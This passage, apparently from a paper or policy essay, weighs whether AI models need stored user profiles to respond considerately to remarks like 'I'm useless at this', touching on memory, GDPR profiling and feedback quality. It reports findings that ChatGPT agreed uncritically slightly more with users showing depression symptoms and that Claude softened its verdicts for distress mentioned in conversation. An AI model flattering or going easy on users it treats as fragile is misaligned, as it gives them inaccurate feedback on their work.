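Developers can reply that an assistant doesn't need a profile of the user to be considerate. A teacher who hears "I'm useless at this" can choose their words carefully without opening a file on the pupil. An assistant could likewise respond to what the applicant has just written and keep no record. The information would be recent, and the applicant would know where it came from and could correct it at once.

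Sehgal and colleagues found some signs that ChatGPT's replies vary with the conversation and not with the kind of person having it. ChatGPT agreed uncritically slightly more often with people who had more symptoms of depression, but the difference was not robust once the researchers adjusted for the topic and other factors.

The reply is less convincing for assistants that have a memory. Li and colleagues note that a user's emotional state may be disclosed by the user, signalled in the conversation or stored by the system. In practice, a remark can pass from one of these categories to another. If the software saves "I'm useless at this" without being asked, a remark that first prompted a considerate response becomes part of a profile of the user. A developer who relies on this argument would have to keep such remarks out of memory or ask before saving them.

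Discarding the remark doesn't remove the legal duties either. The GDPR covers any use of personal data, including use that lasts only seconds, and its definition of profiling doesn't require storage. Storing nothing does reduce the risk of leaks and reuse, and it leaves no label for the applicant to discover later.

It also doesn't guarantee good feedback. Claude softened its verdicts more for distress mentioned in conversation than for distress in stored notes, so an assistant can treat someone as fragile without keeping any record of them.

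Finally, an assistant that responds only to what users say can't help vulnerable users who don't mention their difficulties. Even among the people with at least moderate symptoms of depression, about 98% of conversations contained no sustained self-criticism. If one of these people asked for help with a cover letter, the assistant would probably see only that request, and the effect of its praise would depend on its default wording.
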